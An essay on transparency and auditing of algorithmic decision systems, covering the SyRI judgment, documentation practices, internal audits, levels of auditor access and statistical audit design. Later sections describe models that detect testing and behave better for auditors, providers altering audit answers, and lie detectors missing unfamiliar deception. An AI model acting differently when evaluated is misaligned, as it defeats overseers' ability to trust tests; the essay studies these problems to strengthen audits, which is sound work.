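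Lazar also replies to London that we accept poorly understood medicines because trials can verify that they work, we have grounds to trust doctors, and doctors want what their patients want. Government and corporate uses of algorithms often meet none of these conditions. For example, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a model predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what that defendant would have done if released. Lazar adds that accuracy alone would not be enough, because people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

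### The SyRI judgment

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government system for detecting welfare, tax and labour fraud. It linked files from several public bodies, including data on work, taxes, property and housing, and produced a "risk report" on anyone who seemed worth investigating. The authorities entered these reports in a register but did not separately notify the people concerned, who could find out only by asking. Between 2008 and 2014, Dutch authorities used SyRI or its precursors in 22 projects, and 19 of the 21 completed projects targeted particular neighbourhoods. Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them.

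The Hague District Court ruled in 2020 that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires a state that interferes with the right to private life to strike a fair balance between that right and the public interest. The court accepted that preventing fraud served the public interest, but it found no fair balance because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). It declared that the legislation had no binding effect. The judgment concerned only the legislation as it stood, so it did not rule out automated fraud detection altogether.

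The claimants said SyRI used data mining and deep learning, which relies on large neural networks, while the state described a much simpler system. The state withheld the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour if they knew them. The judges therefore could not check the state's description or establish whether SyRI was a learned system.

The Houston ruling closely follows Citron's argument, since it depended on whether a teacher facing dismissal could find an error. The Hague judgment is closer to Lazar's argument. The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, and the court objected that nobody outside the government could verify how it worked. The judgment only partly matches Lazar's argument, however, because the court relied on the right to private life, not on a theory of democratic authority.

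### Having someone to hold responsible

When a learned system harms someone, several people may have contributed. Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence* (2023), use a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which may be a court, a regulator, a non-profit group or the public. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. From this, together with Lazar's remarks on accountability, one can construct the following argument:

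1. People whose choices lead to a wrongful decision should have to justify them and, where appropriate, face consequences.
2. Harm from a learned system can come from its data, its training, the way staff use it or a mixture of these, and different people control each.
3. A forum cannot tell whose choices mattered unless those people disclose what they did and let others examine the system.
4. Developers and deployers must therefore keep and disclose such information, and give a competent forum the means to test it.

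When someone is wrongly refused housing benefit, a contractor may have mislabelled the training data, a manager may have set the cut-off score too low, and a caseworker may have approved the refusal without reading it. If nobody recorded who did what, each can plausibly blame the others or the software. Lazar adds that contractors often make choices nobody authorised them to make. For example, governments have left much copyright enforcement to online platforms, which remove too much material because they want to avoid liability.

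The table compares the duties that follow from each argument. Its last column covers audits whose findings stay confidential, because deployers often prefer such audits.

| Reason for openness | Who has the duty | What they must provide | Would a confidential audit be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | The agency that decides | Grounds and records for the decision, and a fair hearing | No, because the person affected needs the grounds |
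| Knowing the rules | Institutions that people cannot avoid | The rules, the reasons for them, ways to meet them and free expert help | No, because people cannot plan around rules they do not know |
| Justifying power | Public bodies and companies that govern | Explanations of the system that a competent citizen could follow | Sometimes, if the public's representatives receive the findings |
| Holding someone responsible | Developers and deployers | A record of who chose what, and a means of testing the system | Yes, if the findings can lead to consequences |

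### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), object that people hold algorithms to a standard that human decision-makers do not meet. Judges and managers cannot observe their own brain processes, and they sometimes invent the reasons they offer afterwards. We still accept explanations that cite their beliefs, aims and evidence. Zerilli and colleagues think the same sort of explanation should suffice for an algorithm, and that regulators who want to see its inner workings may be asking for more than is useful.

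Lazar replies that institutions can explain decisions without looking into anyone's mind. A benefits office can state which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had the authority to decide. Vredenburgh avoids the charge by applying the right to explanation to human bureaucracies as well. There is also reason to ask somewhat more of software. A prejudiced bail judge affects the defendants in one courtroom, whereas the head of the company behind the COMPAS risk tool could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by changing one design choice.

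Lazar's position is closer to that of Zerilli and colleagues than it first appears, because neither requires a technical account of the system's internals for a decision to be acceptable. The objection succeeds against a rule that bans the use of a model until someone can interpret its parameters. It is weak against the demands in the Houston case, where the teachers asked only for the due process already owed to any public employee facing dismissal.

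### Seeing without the power to act

*Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) challenges the assumption that people who can see a system can understand and control it. A developer can release so much material that the important parts are hard to find. The code may mean little to the people it affects, and it may change soon after they have studied it. If nobody has the power to act on what they learn, disclosure may only make people cynical. The paper also objects to making individuals responsible for oversight, and recommends examining the whole system of people and machines, not just the software.

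Amsterdam's welfare model fits this criticism, since the city's Participation Council saw the plans and asked the city to stop but could not force it to. Hauer and colleagues agree that disclosure alone seldom allows a proper judgment. They add "inspectability", the ability of a third party to test a system by experiment, for instance by submitting artificial cases whose correct answers are known. Inspectability helps third parties understand a system but gives them no power over its use.

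Defenders of transparency can accept most of this. Vredenburgh notes that an explanation of a benefit refusal is useless without an appeal process, and so is an appeal process if people cannot tell whether they have grounds to appeal. In Houston, the union's findings mattered because a court could stop the district from using the scores. Legislators who require disclosure should therefore also decide who can act on it, with what powers and by when. Otherwise a developer can comply fully without changing anything for the people affected.

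### Published rules and gaming

The Dutch state kept SyRI secret for a common reason. If people know what a system looks for, some will change their behaviour to get a better result without changing the facts the system is meant to assess. An earlier Dutch project compared benefit recipients' water use with the living arrangements they had reported. A person who falsely claimed to live at an address could defeat that check by leaving a tap running.

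Vredenburgh answers that institutions should tell people what causes good results, but need not reveal every proxy they use to measure them. University rankings, for example, may count recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare. If universities know this, they may build gyms and neglect the students, but if they learn what improves welfare, their efforts to rise in the rankings will do students some good. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) makes a related point about developers. A credit model might learn that well-dressed people repay their loans more often, but dressing well doesn't make anyone creditworthy. A careful developer would reject such a model because borrowers could easily manipulate it.

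These answers do not help much with fraud, where investigators may have to rely on indicators that offenders can hide. For such cases Lazar proposes that officials explain the system in confidence to elected representatives, as a military would explain its use of AI. This satisfies the argument about justifying power, but a person under suspicion still cannot contest the decision. A reasonable compromise is to keep the indicators secret while officials choose whom to investigate, and to disclose the relevant ones to a person before taking a benefit away. Some fraudsters would learn from these disclosures, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is to penalise people for reasons they cannot answer. The risk of gaming does not justify an agency withholding a model from a court that can examine it in private. Companies raise separate objections about trade secrets and security.

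### Why a hard-to-read mechanism is no excuse

Developers sometimes say that they cannot explain a system because nobody understands how it works. Kroll considers this a category error, since it treats the mechanism as the only thing to understand. People build a system for a purpose, and to decide that it is good enough for that purpose, they must have set requirements, made assumptions and chosen a measure of success. An outsider can examine all of these without being able to read the model. With the health-cost algorithm, for instance, it would have been enough to ask the developer why spending was a good measure of need.

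Kroll distinguishes two ways of examining a system. "Intensional" examination covers its design. An auditor can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the team rejected and why, and how the team knows that the finished system meets its goals. Engineers in safety-critical industries already answer such questions in assurance cases, documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. "Extensional" examination covers the system's inputs, outputs and effects on the world. It is useful when a company withholds its design documents, or when it documents the design honestly but the designers' assumptions were wrong.

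Kroll concludes that inscrutability is a choice made by those who control a system. They may have withheld information from the people affected, or applied a learning method to data without deciding what the result was supposed to capture. Kroll calls it malpractice to use such inadequate technology, or to fail to make a system's results reproducible when they should be. Even a system that uses randomness can be built to let its operators repeat a past run exactly.

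Kroll disagrees with Vredenburgh about individual explanations. An explanation of one output can sound plausible even when the output is wrong, and people tend to believe a machine's answers. Such an explanation also reveals little about how a system treats whole groups. Kroll prefers policies that disclose developers' assumptions, choices and judgments of the system's fitness. These policies would greatly help with public oversight and with finding out who is responsible, but they would be less useful to a claimant who accepts that the system is generally fit and believes it made a mistake in her case. She still needs the grounds and records that Citron's argument requires.

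Kroll's argument also works best when a system has a definite purpose. Lazar observes that large general-purpose models acquire abilities that their developers did not predict and cannot explain, so a developer's statement of purpose may cover only a small part of what such a model can do. An agency that wants to use one to sort benefit claims can still define that task, test the model on it and prevent staff from using it for anything else. On Kroll's reasoning, the agency should not use the model to decide claims if it has no evidence that the model is fit for the task, regardless of how hard the model is to understand.

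## Records and checks during development

Kroll wants outsiders to question developers about their purposes, assumptions and choices. A developer can answer reliably only if someone recorded those choices at the time. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that medical cost was a poor target for the health-cost algorithm, but nobody can tell from a model whether its developer considered illness as a target and rejected it, or never thought of it.

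Evidence of decisions made during development can disappear unless the team records them. Suppose the team building a housing benefit model drops 600 old claims because the income field is blank. If most of those claimants were self-employed, the model will have few such people to learn from, but nothing in its parameters will show that the claims existed. A manager may also have accepted a known weakness to launch on time. Without a signed note, nobody can later establish who accepted it or what they knew.

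Auditors need records of failed versions to interpret the test score of the version the team kept. Suppose the team trains 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on 400 fresh claims. The standard error of each result is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or two percentage points, so the best of 20 independent results will be close to 84% on average. If the team keeps only the best version and its score, an auditor cannot tell that the extra points are luck.

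Sometimes the data used to build a system is no longer available. MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota, started in 1997 with about 2.8 million ratings from an older service. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) says that the company that held those ratings withdrew them in 2004, and that privacy concerns now prevent anyone from downloading them. Even when privacy justifies deleting data, a developer can still keep a description of what it deleted and why.

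### An internal audit in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit that a company's own staff can carry out before launch. Its stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper uses the example of a fictional consultancy, Company X, which has promised to respect five principles, including fairness, safety and privacy. One client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the other, Happy-Go-Lucky, runs photo booths and wants the camera to take a picture when customers smile.

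During scoping, the product team gives the auditors its requirements document and a statement of the principles the product must meet. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, with help from independent experts and members of groups the system might harm. The photo booth raises few concerns, since the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer. A bad screening tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family, so Company X could turn the job down before anyone writes code.

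Auditors start mapping by reviewing existing documents, including those on earlier versions, and interviewing the people building the system. They produce a list of who is responsible for what, a diagram of the system and a first failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). FMEA is an engineering method for listing foreseeable failures and their consequences so that testers can begin with the worst. False alarms from the screening tool would overwhelm staff and might separate families, while missed cases would leave children in danger. How to balance these errors is a question of values, and at this stage auditors can require the team to give reasons for its choice. Auditors can also identify possible harms from the photo booth, which may not work for people with autism or people from cultures where smiling for photographs is less usual.

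The auditors then collect the design documents and the descriptions of the data and model, and compare them with a checklist of what the team should have produced. They can delay the rest of the audit until the documents are complete. If something is missing, they can require the team to write it or write it themselves, though an account written afterwards is weaker evidence because people may make their reasons seem neater than they were. For the photo booth, the documents show that about 78% of the people in CelebA, the public collection of face photographs used for training, are 45 or younger. The documents also include a warning against treating a smile as proof of happiness.

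For testing, the auditors need the working system, the documents and the priorities from the FMEA. They try to make the system fail, using altered photographs for the booth and invented profiles for the screening tool. Some profiles differ only in features associated with race or poverty. The auditors record the results and rank each risk by likelihood and severity in a chart. The booth's smile detector works worse for some underrepresented groups, which is a reason to block the release of that version.

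In the reflection stage, auditors and engineers compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan to reduce the risks. The auditors gather everything into a design history file, an idea borrowed from medical devices, and summarise it in a report. The company must then decide whether to launch. Company X could approve the photo booth after retraining the model on more varied faces and leaving the smile trigger off unless a customer chooses it. It might delay or cancel the screening tool.

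The case is invented, so it illustrates what an audit could catch but is no evidence that real companies would stop. Raji and colleagues also do not specify how close the error rates of different groups must be for a system to pass. Their auditors present findings to the company's leaders, who can overrule them.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Datasheets and model cards contain much of this evidence. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how the developer collected it and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of the collection. An auditor can use it to check whether the people in the data resemble those the system will be used on. A model card describes a model's intended uses, how the developer tested it and how well it worked for different groups. With a good card, an auditor can repeat the tests and check whether a deployer is using the model for something its developer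 never tested.

A system card covers the whole product, but the term has two meanings. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) uses it for the scorecard from a formal audit. The audit's 56 criteria cover the data, model, code and surrounding system, including what the developer did to assess and reduce problems. AI companies also use the term for reports they write about their own products, so readers should check who wrote the card.

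Developers document technical details much better than limits and risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, about 60% covered uses to avoid, and only about 20% discussed interpretability. Public records for medical devices have similar gaps. They gave the size of the test sample for 46.7% of 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 1995 and 2023, and patient demographics for 4.5%, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. A hospital usually cannot learn from these records whether the developer tested a device on patients like its own.

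Popular models and datasets tend to have more complete documentation, while datasets labelled by crowds of online workers tend to have less (*AdaQE-CG* (2026) found a correlation of −0.38). This is a problem for auditors, who particularly need to know what instructions the workers had when many strangers chose the labels.

Large AI companies do not do much better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies an average of about 41 points out of 100, compared with 58 for the companies in the previous year's index. Part of the fall may come from the method, because the index changed its criteria in 2025 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*) and the researchers had to gather information on six companies themselves. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in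 2024 but not in 2025. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so an auditor cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers.

The available cards for AI agents often describe the underlying model rather than the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 safety entries. Only four agents had their own system card. The others had at best a card for the underlying model, although an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) makes the same criticism of system cards in general, and adds that they lack a history of changes and of hazards that have been fixed.

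These counts cover only what developers publish. Some developers may keep fuller records that they would show an auditor in confidence. A complete model card can also be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and what independent users got.

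### Extra records for a learned planner

A model card describes a model at one moment, but a planner's behaviour also depends on what it was rewarded for, the environment it was trained in and how far ahead it plans. Gilbert and colleagues designed the Reward Report, a form for documenting systems that act repeatedly and change over time. It covers the system's goals, design, tests and known failures, and includes a log of every revision. The table adds to this form records that an auditor would need to rerun a planner's search or an older version of the planner.

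| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Reward or cost function, with all revisions | To see what the developer trained the planner to seek, and which version led to a given behaviour |
| Source of demonstrations | To check whose habits the planner copied and which situations they never faced |
| Simulator version and settings | To repeat old tests and tell the planner's errors from the simulator's |
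| Search budget | To test the planner as deployed, since it may choose differently if it can examine fewer plans |
| Planning horizon | To know which consequences were too distant for the planner to consider |
| Saved checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters made during training | To find out when a behaviour first appeared |
| Hard limits on actions | To separate what the planner learned from what other software prevents |
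| Known failures | To repeat the same tests after each revision |

Gilbert and colleagues illustrate several of these records with an invented deployment of Project Flow, a real research test bed for traffic control. A learned controller recommends speeds to connected cars near a Californian freeway exit in order to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. It may not form explicit plans, but its developers need much the same records. At each moment its reward is:

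r = v_des − |v_des − v| − α × Σ max(h_max − h_i, 0)

Here v is the overall speed of traffic and v_des is the desired speed, 25 metres per second. The gap between controlled car i and the car ahead is h_i, measured in seconds, and h_max is one second. The weight α is 0.1. Collisions count indirectly, because they end the simulation and prevent any further reward. A car that follows half a second too closely lowers the reward by 0.05 points, the same as slowing all traffic by 0.05 metres per second. An auditor who has the function can question that trade-off without running the controller.

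Engineers can also use the log to explain a failure. Six weeks after launch, the controller was earning less reward on the road than in simulation. The engineers suspected that either the simulated drivers were unrealistic or the simulated road, at 500 metres, was too short. They compared the simulated drivers with traffic data from 2019, found them realistic, and extended the road to 800 metres. The problem then seemed to go away. Without a record of the simulator's settings, the engineers could not have ruled out the simulated drivers as the cause.

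An auditor would need to know the discount on future rewards, as well as the length of the road, to determine the system's horizon. The training procedure multiplies a reward t steps ahead by 0.999ᵗ, and each step lasts 0.2 seconds, so a reward loses half its weight after about 693 steps, or 2 minutes 19 seconds.

Search settings mattered when AlphaGo, a predecessor of MuZero, lost the fourth game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its search was designed to discard unpromising lines of play, and it failed to recognise the importance of Lee's 78th move. To reproduce such a failure, an auditor needs the network, the search budget and the rules for discarding moves.

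The people who supply examples or ratings can also shape a system. Paid raters of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 were less willing than ordinary users to mark its replies as rude. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have had different cultural backgrounds. An auditor could investigate this only with a record of who the raters were.

Outsiders can rarely fill gaps in development records later. When Gilbert and colleagues completed a Reward Report for MuZero, they had to write "Not documented" under engineering tricks, and they noted that the flow of training data was also poorly documented.

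### When a team audits itself

The main criticism of internal audits is that they can become a formality. Company X, for instance, earns money by delivering the photo booth software and also employs the auditors who check it. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that an audit can end up only protecting the organisation's reputation. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, add that without clear standards, claims that a system has been audited are hard for outsiders to verify and may even make harm worse. For example, Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, reported a security test by an outside firm but gave no methods or results.

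The available tools may add to the problem. Ojewale and colleagues (2024) counted 376 audit tools for evaluating systems but only 61 for accountability work, such as communicating findings or campaigning for change. A team can therefore find far more tools for measuring a fault than for getting someone to fix it.

Raji and colleagues reply that insiders can examine training data and unfinished models that outsiders seldom see. They recommend that auditors follow a fixed procedure and ask open-ended questions, such as how engineers assessed a risk, because yes-or-no questions encourage box-ticking. They also note that internal audits have helped control risks in aviation and pharmaceuticals, though only alongside other checks.

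Internal auditors' access is a good reason to have internal audits, but it does not guarantee that a company will act on them. Open-ended questions help only a little, since a team can answer them with paragraphs that are no more informative than a ticked box. Records made during development are a better safeguard, because outside auditors can later check the team's account against them. For this to work, the team has to set its pass marks before it sees the results, name the person who can stop the release, and keep old entries when it adds new ones.

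Gilbert and colleagues also want developers to name in advance the events that will trigger a review, such as a collision. Their traffic example suggests that this may not be enough. Officials noticed in April that the controller was holding up diesel vehicles, but decided to track the problem without changing the controller. They discussed the figures in May. In June, residents complained about diesel vehicles on their streets, and the officials used the log to trace the cause quickly. Nothing had obliged them to fix the fault during the two months they had known about it.

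## How much access an auditor needs and what tests can show

An outside auditor can check a developer's account against its records only if the developer hands them over, and can test the model only if the developer or deployer allows it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that developers have strong reasons to limit access unless a law requires them to grant it. What auditors can conclude depends on what they are allowed to see and how many tests they can run.

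### Three kinds of access

With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine and alter the model's weights (its trained parameters) and its internal activity. Developers can also grant grey-box access, which lies between the two, for example by revealing the probabilities behind each answer but not the weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built and use the system, including data, code, documents and internal test results.

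Suppose an auditor has black-box access to a system that decides benefit claims, and submits 1,000 pairs of invented claims that are identical except that one claimant in each pair is disabled. If the system clearly refuses the disabled claimants more often, the auditor has shown that disability affects its decisions, at least in claims like these. But the auditor sees only the final output, so they cannot tell whether the difference comes from the model or from a filter that the agency added afterwards.

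An auditor with white-box access can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the system fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a few new examples) to test whether it still has an ability that the developer tried to remove.

Casper and colleagues illustrate another benefit of white-box access with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its users' views. An auditor who can only ask the chatbot questions can only collect examples of it pandering, or not pandering, to conservatives and liberals. With white-box access, the auditor can use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept from a network's internal activity, to check whether the network represents the user's politics at all. If the probe finds no sign of this, the auditor has stronger evidence that the chatbot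 will not pander in this way. These methods are imperfect, though, and a probe can miss information that is there.

Outside-the-box access can reveal a bad choice before it does much harm. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when it ranked posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the ranking formula could have questioned the weight much earlier.

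| Access | What the auditor can do | What the results can support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and record outputs | Rates of error or refusal; proof that a particular failure occurs | Why it occurs; whether untried inputs cause other failures |
| White-box | Read and change weights and internal activity; fine-tune | Stronger searches for failures; evidence about causes and hidden abilities | Why the developer made its choices; how staff use the output |
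| Outside-the-box | Read data, code, documents and internal test results | Judgments about the developer's target, methods and response to known problems | How the finished model behaves |

### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they must guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. When they find a failure, they learn little about how to fix it.

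Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. The same training data or procedure can produce many models that behave differently, so an auditor has to test the finished model to learn how it behaves. Black-box tests also reveal little of the developer's technology, and auditors can use the same procedure on systems with very different designs. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to everything behind a model, partly because nobody could tailor a large number of audits to each system's details.

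These positions overlap. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot show a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful.

Researchers disagree about who has to justify further access. Cen and Alur would start with queries and add only the access that a clearly defined test requires. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the public needs a high level of scrutiny, since an auditor may not know in advance what to test for. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project supports their view, because people found it by reading a model.

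They also differ over how far to trust a system's answers. Human recruiters can pretend to be fair during an audit, but Cen and Alur write that black-box results from an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's outputs on those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as future work, so their guarantee holds only if the auditor is querying the real system.

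Cen later helped to test how much access matters. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors with small neural networks and gave them different amounts of access, data and computing power. The results depended heavily on the task:

- **Estimating a fairness gap.** The simulated auditor estimated the difference between two groups' average predictions. With a reasonably large network, more queries cut its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Seeing inside the model cut the error by only 1 to 3 points.
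- **Detecting false answers.** Here the developer sometimes reported the model's output for a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, and seeing the internal layers added about another 0.11.
- **Detecting lies by language models.** With 3,000 examples and no internal access, the average AUC was 0.90. With only 100 examples and one internal layer it was 0.92, and with 3,000 examples and one layer it was 0.98. Further layers added 0.01 or less each.

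The lie detectors' average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on types of lie that were not in their training data. On one type of lie, more internal access made some of them worse. An auditor who relied on such a detector could miss an unfamiliar kind of deception even with excellent access.

These findings support Cen and Alur when the criterion is a rate of outputs, and Casper and colleagues when the auditor has reason to doubt the answers. They do not settle the dispute, because the experiments did not test access to weights or training data, and two of the three tasks used tiny models with five inputs.

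### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur offer a method for working out what a particular audit needs. They treat it as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding between two claims on limited evidence. Let f be the system and g(f) the amount by which it exceeds a limit, so that the system complies if g(f) is zero or less. If a rule allows the selection rates of two groups to differ by at most η, then:

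g(f) = |rate for group 1 − rate for group 2| − η

Before looking at any results, the auditor has to settle four things:

1. The presumption, which is what the auditor will conclude unless the evidence overturns it. It can be that the system complies or that it does not.
2. The evidence, such as how many cases to examine and where they come from.
3. The threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be to overturn the presumption.
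4. The assumptions, for example that the test cases resemble the people the system will judge.

An auditor who presumes that a system complies can wrongly flag one that does (a false positive) or clear one that doesn't (a false negative). The test's threshold limits the rate of false positives, often to 5%. The test's power is its chance of catching a system that breaks the rule. With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The auditor can reduce both by collecting more evidence.

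Suppose a hiring model selects 30% of men and 24% of women. The women's rate is exactly 80% of the men's, which puts it on the borderline that American regulators use. The auditor presumes that the true rates are equal, accepts a 5% risk of a false positive and wants 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 856

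The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With only 200 people in each group, the power falls to about 27%, so the auditor would miss the gap almost three times out of four. Detecting a smaller gap, such as the one between 30% and 27%, requires about 3,550 people per group.

An auditor who finds no significant gap has therefore not shown that the system is fair. To show that, the auditor would have to presume that a gap exists and test whether the data rule it out. Suppose the employer must prove that the gap is under two percentage points, and the model actually selects 27% of both groups. With the same 5% significance level and 80% power, the employer would need about 8,400 people per group.

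The presumption also affects how much data an employer wants to disclose. If auditors presume compliance, the employer benefits from releasing very little, because weak evidence rarely overturns the presumption. But if they presume non-compliance, the employer has to supply enough data to clear itself. Cen and Alur criticise the rules under New York's hiring-tool law for requiring statistically significant audits without stating which presumption applies.

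Auditors who check many criteria need to adjust for the number of tests, because a fully compliant system has about a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent tests at the 5% level. On the other hand, black-box access lets auditors choose each query based on earlier answers, which gives them more power than a fixed file of past decisions.

In the hiring example, the auditor needs the model's outputs and a realistic sample of applicants, so black-box access may well be enough if the employer also describes who applies. Finding out why the gap exists, or whether the employer knew about it, requires more access.

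### Showing that a failure is rare

For some systems the important question is whether a serious failure is rare enough. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs enough trials that a system failing exactly that often would get through them all only 5% of the time:

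(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, an auditor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the auditor needs about 47,400 trials to support the same conclusion. With 1,000 trials and no failures, the auditor can show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a large agency, since it would mean 100 failures in a million claims.

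The result also applies only to situations like those in the trials. An odd phrase might make a system fail every time but never appear in 30,000 ordinary inputs. Casper and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. The calculation above assumes the trials are independent and representative.

A hypothesis test can include a worst-case requirement, such as a limit on the harm from any input in a given set, but random queries cannot prove that a system meets it. This is a good reason to ask for white-box access when the concern is deliberate attack, because attackers look for the worst input and auditors need to search for it too.

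### Why planners are harder to test

Each situation a learned planner faces depends on the previous one and on what the planner did, so the situations are not independent trials. A driving planner that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. That is more than the 30,000 trials calculated above, but they all come from one drive, perhaps on one road in good weather, so an auditor can learn very little from them about how the planner performs in snow or city traffic.

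An auditor can roughly correct for correlation between steps by dividing the number of steps by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of steps in each run and ρ is the average correlation between two steps in the same run. Suppose an auditor has 30 runs of 1,000 steps each. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the divisor is about 11, so the 30,000 steps are worth about 2,700 independent ones. The auditor can avoid the problem by counting each complete run as one trial, but would then need about 30,000 runs.

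Small failure rates also add up over many steps. If a planner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error at each step, and the errors are independent, it has almost a 10% chance of making at least one serious error over 1,000 steps.

The planner's own actions also affect which situations it faces. If an auditor replays recordings of human drivers, the planner faces only situations that those drivers got into. A planner that follows other cars more closely than they did will have to brake hard in situations they never faced. Similarly, if an update makes the planner change lanes sooner, it will meet different traffic, and test results from earlier versions may no longer apply.

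An auditor has to let the planner act in a simulator or a supervised trial, and needs a way to find difficult situations without waiting for them to occur. White-box access helps find them. Casper and colleagues report that it allows stronger attacks on agents trained by trial and error.

### Whether the auditor tested the system people use

All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way for the auditor as for the public. It might behave better for the auditor if a dishonest provider gives the auditor different answers, or if the model detects signs that it is being tested. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons that testing only the final version before release is not enough.

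*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that a provider may need to change only a few answers to hide an unfair gap between groups. Auditors can compare some of the audit answers with those from the public service, or hide from the provider which queries belong to the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes that auditors also use their knowledge of the task to decide which models are plausible. They can then investigate answers that no plausible model would give.

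Even an honest company can give auditors a version of a model that differs from the deployed one. Brundage and colleagues point out that the same model can behave differently if the company changes the model's standing instructions, filters, tools or memory. A company may also run many models at once, so auditors can correctly clear the best-known product without examining a riskier internal version.

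To check that the deployed model is the one audited, an auditor can record a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if the file changes. This identifies the file but does not prove that the public service uses it. The auditor can also record statistical patterns in the model's outputs and look for the same patterns in the public service. A stronger method is hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what software it is running. In each case the auditor needs a record of the settings around the model, and the findings should lapse if the model or those settings change in ways that matter.

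### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on trust. The forecasts in the table date from January 2026.

| Level | Access and duration | What auditors take on trust | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, with some extra outputs and internal information, for weeks or a few months | The company's statements are largely true | Already possible |
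| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, some training data, internal records and staff interviews, for months | The company is not actively deceiving them, and the parts they sample are typical | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything, for several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
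| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including unannounced inspections and tests of computer hardware | The company has no method of evasion unknown to the experts who designed the checks | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

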